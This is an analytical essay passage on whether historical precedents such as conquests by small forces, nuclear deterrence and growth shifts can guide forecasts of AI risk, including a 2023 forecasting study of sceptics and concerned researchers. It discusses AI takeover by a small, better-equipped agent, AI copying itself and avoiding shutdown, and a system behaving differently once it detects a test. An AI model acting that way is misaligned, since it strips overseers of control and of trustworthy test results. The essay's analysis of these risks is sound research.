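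Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who has worked on AI risk, proposed a third reference class in a 2020 essay about three conquerors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with forces of at most a few thousand. Kokotajlo takes these cases to show that a small group with somewhat better technology and strategy can take over a much larger society. An AI system might therefore do the same without being vastly superior in every respect.

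One objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that tens of thousands of local allies fought for Cortés, and smallpox killed many of his enemies. The allies do not weaken it much, because an AI system could recruit people too. A bigger weakness is that all three of his examples succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. The successes show that such conquests are possible, but estimating how likely they are would require a list of all similar expeditions, including the failures.

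In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare AI rivalry to nuclear deterrence. They expect states to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". But a government may find it much harder to judge a rival's progress in AI than to count its missile silos. Iskander Rehman, writing in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*, adds that nuclear strategists never had to worry about whether a weapon's aims would stay compatible with its owner's.

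| Reference class | What it suggests | Where AI may differ |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | States have decades to adapt | AI could do some of the adapting |
| Shifts in growth rate | Change comes within one doubling of the economy | Two to four cases can't establish a pattern |
| Conquests by small forces | A small group can take over a large society | The best-known cases are all successes |
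| Nuclear weapons | Rivals deter each other | Progress is hard to observe, and the system may not obey its owner |
| One species replacing another | The less intelligent side loses | People design and test AI systems |

Some scholars combine the classes. Rehman cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will probably resemble a mix of the printing press, the steam engine and the atomic bomb. Rehman thinks historical analogies are better for raising questions than for setting probabilities. Using them this way doesn't help a forecaster who has to give a number, but it is sensible because each class gives governments something different to watch, such as how quickly firms adopt AI or whether rivals can see each other's progress.

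### The dispute over outside views

An inside view is a prediction based on the details of a case, and an outside view is one based on how similar cases turned out. A family that lists every job in a kitchen renovation might expect it to take six weeks, although similar renovations usually take twelve. The outside view tends to be more accurate in such cases because people overlook what could go wrong.

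Hanson wanted forecasters to use outside views, which are based on similar past cases, for AI too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky, 2005) that no past situation was similar enough. He argued that an outside view needs data that come close to independent draws from the same process. Anything else, he argued, was only an analogy, and people tended to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be. He also thought that nobody could give a numerical estimate of when AI would arrive. Hanson replied that the article they were discussing did not require data so close to independent draws.

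Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the issue in 2008, in a series of blog posts that later became a book. In one post, *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky used a passage from Plato in which Socrates argues that death must lead back to life because sleep leads back to waking. In forecasting terms, Plato could have called this an outside view, with sleep as the reference class for death. But death only looks like sleep, and a forecaster who doesn't know what causes either has no reason to expect the same thing to follow both.

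Yudkowsky preferred what he called a weak inside view, which means reasoning from causes to the direction of a change without claiming to know its size or date. He used it to predict that AI would speed up progress in a way that earlier growth did not show, and he complained that Hanson was only extending the graph of that growth.

He later called the stalemate "reference class tennis". *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes a blogger who dismissed the idea of an AI-driven "singularity" by classing it with all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson's class of growth shifts pointed the other way. Both were outside views, and neither side could show that the other's class was wrong. A success rate of 0% is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since no single bomb had ever destroyed a city until August 1945.

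Hanson's conclusions from outside views depend heavily on the question he asks. His reference class for growth allows for a sudden and enormous change, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he put human-level AI at least a century away. He reasoned that most innovation consists of many small steps, so AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning.

Extending a trend has misled people too. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal mining. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly disagreements about how technology and history develop, and that expertise in AI does not settle them.

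Yudkowsky was right that calling a loose analogy an outside view does not make it evidence. But if AI has no precedent, nobody can check how well inside views have predicted similar events either. His objection is therefore a reason for everyone to be less confident, including people who are sure of disaster.

### A study of why people disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied 22 people to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger from AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Eleven were sceptics, who had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts. The other 11, called "concerned" in the study, were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the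 field. The organisers found some of this second group through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, made forecasts, argued online and had one-to-one video calls in which they tried to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

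| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
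| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussions hardly narrowed the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, and so revised the base rate within the reference class of species.

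The participants and organisers also came up with about 250 questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents.

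The two groups therefore agreed that very capable AI was coming, but their estimates of when it would take control of events differed by four centuries. On the sceptics' timetable, the third premise of the strong claim would not fully apply for many generations, and people would have plenty of time to collect new cases.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that much of the disagreement came from worldviews that had little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the fate of species that met a more intelligent one, and thought that AI would change the world too much for base rates to help. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary to expect humanity to die out or to survive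 alongside something more intelligent.

One participant noticed that the groups also calculated the risk in opposite ways. Sceptics asked what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If extinction requires five separate failures, each with a 30% chance, the risk is about 0.24%. Concerned participants asked what would have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires five separate successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only about a third. Both calculations are correct, but the first assumes that humanity survives by default and the second that it dies out by default.

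A forecaster who puts the risk as low as 0.12% must be very confident in the choice of reference class. If one class implied a risk of 20% and another a risk of practically zero, the forecaster would have to give the first a weight of only 0.6% to arrive at 0.12%. One concerned participant argued that the existence of different reference classes should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points. Sceptics could answer that even the alarming precedents rarely involved extinction, since conquered peoples usually survived, and that few of the goals an AI might have would require killing everyone.

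The study's organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how opinion divides more widely. Some of the conditional forecasts were also unstable. For example, the median concerned participant treated AI killing growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030 as a bad sign after about ten minutes' thought, but as a good sign after about an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that there is no evidence anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods.

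### What might hold for any agents

One reply to the strong claim is that some constraints don't depend on who makes the decisions. Resources are scarce, fighting destroys some of them, and promises are hard to enforce. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used facts like these to explain why states fight. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 worth of each side's resources. War is then worth 30 to each state, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 30. They may still fight if they misjudge the odds, or if one can't trust the other to keep to the deal.

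This reasoning applies whether or not the states have human leaders, but AI could change the numbers. If both sides wrongly believe they have a 55% chance of winning, each will demand at least 35, which still leaves room for a deal. If both relied on AI systems that cared little about losses, each might put the cost of war at only 2 instead of 20. Each would then demand at least 53, and no deal could satisfy both.

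Trust could also become harder. If one side expects AI to raise its chance of winning to 90% next year, its rival may prefer fighting now, for an expected payoff of 30, to accepting whatever terms it could get later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to consider sabotage for much the same reason. AI might help here too, for instance if two governments could inspect each other's systems and confirm what they would do. But each would still have to make sure its rival was using the system it had inspected.

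General reasoning of this kind has held up through at least one great social change. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, cites the Black Death as an example of a change in the structure of society within a single lifetime. The plague killed 30–50% of England's population. Parliament tried to hold wages down by law in 1351 but failed because workers had become scarce. Someone could have predicted that wages would rise without knowing of an earlier plague on that scale. But the scarcity of workers did not determine what would happen to serfdom, which broke down in England, while landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it.

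Participants in the forecasting study drew opposite conclusions from scarcity. Sceptics pointed out that violence takes energy and time and exposes the attacker to risk, which is why predators choose their attacks carefully. Concerned participants replied that people control resources that would help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Both arguments could apply to any agent, so the outcome depends on how the attacker's gains compare with its losses, which nobody has measured. Abstract constraints such as scarcity can therefore rule out some predictions and help identify what to measure, but they don't show how likely the remaining outcomes are.

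### Learning from gradual change

If the change is gradual, strategists may be able to learn from cases in which AI plays a growing part. Many sceptics in the study expected long delays between inventing a technology and using it widely. One concerned participant thought the sceptics' most interesting and helpful point was the time needed to build AI into the economy.

The benefit depends on what strategists need to learn. If AI took over crisis decisions over 20 years and militarised disputes continued at the Cold War rate of about 19 a year, researchers would have about 380 new disputes to study. Researchers would probably have only one or two large wars to study, since these have occurred about once every 13 years since 1940. And a crisis in which frightened leaders rejected an AI system's advice would not reveal much about a crisis in which nobody could reject it.

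If METR or a similar body found no evidence of the dangerous abilities by 2030, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 25% to about 23%. They gave only a 25% chance that such evidence would be found, so its absence would not surprise them much. Some concerned participants also argued that AI that matched human abilities would greatly speed up research on better AI. If so, most of the change would come at the end, when people had the least time to learn from it.

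### New cases and simulations

The last reply is that new evidence may accumulate much faster than in the past. Researchers can run thousands of simulated crises in the time a government needs to get through one real crisis. More runs reduce the error due to chance, but not the error due to a bad simulation. If the true risk of war is 20% and the simulated governments are so aggressive that they fight 30% of the time, 100 runs will give a typical error of about 11 points, and 10,000 runs will only reduce it to about 10.

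Anyone with a copy of an AI system can put it through a simulated crisis a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which nobody could do with President Kennedy and the Cuban missile crisis. If a government planned to let a particular system choose its responses, that system's record in such tests might be a better reference class than all of human history. That record would be a poor guide if the system could tell a test from a real crisis and behaved differently. A government also can't run these tests on a rival's secret system, and developers may replace a model within months of testing it.

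The claim that no data could help is too strong. It is more convincing when limited to the existing record, since the most useful new evidence would come from cases and experiments that involve AI systems.

### Who loses most if the past is no guide

The strong claim undermines confident forecasts of safety and of catastrophe equally. If no past cases supply the odds, neither the sceptics' 0.12% nor the concerned group's 20% has a base rate behind it. Ignorance doesn't make the chance 50% either. Treating catastrophe and its absence as equally likely gives 50%, but treating catastrophe as one of four equally likely outcomes gives 25%. The reference class problem therefore also affects estimates made without data.

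Governments may not need to settle on a probability of catastrophe before they act. One participant in the study thought the policy response should be the same whether the chance that 60% of humanity dies is 1% or 25%. That is reasonable for precautions that require little sacrifice, which would be worth taking at either probability. But a government might reasonably give up much more to avoid the larger risk, so the claim goes too far for measures that require large sacrifices.

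AI strategists would also lack applicable precedents. The written record they are trained on covers people fighting other people, but contains almost nothing about people fighting AI systems or AI systems fighting each other. An AI system might predict that a government will give in to a threat that would have worked coming from another government, but people might react quite differently to a threat from a machine.

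An event can be much less familiar to one side than to the other. When Cortés reached Mexico, Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean islands for more than 25 years. Pizarro knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler captive, and he did the same to the Inca emperor, who had probably never heard of the Aztec ruler's capture. An AI system could have a similar advantage, because it would have read an enormous amount about how people behave, while people would have little experience of how it behaves. Developers can reduce this imbalance by testing the system thoroughly before they deploy it.

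Fast adaptation would help most where feedback is quick, as it is in cyber operations and in the puzzle games that AI models have recently learned to play. An AI system would have little opportunity to practise starting a major war or negotiating the end of one. Human defenders can also use safeguards that don't depend on correct predictions. For example, if a missile launch requires two officers to turn physical keys, software that takes over the command network can't complete the launch by itself.

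The belief that no historical precedent applies to AI could itself make the past a worse guide. Fisher and Severini argue that people who are convinced AI will transform society feel pressure to get there first. A government that sees no precedent may also see little point in waiting for evidence, and may deploy a system before anyone has tested it properly. Its rivals would then have a reason to hurry too, and all of them would have fewer chances to learn from small failures before a large one.
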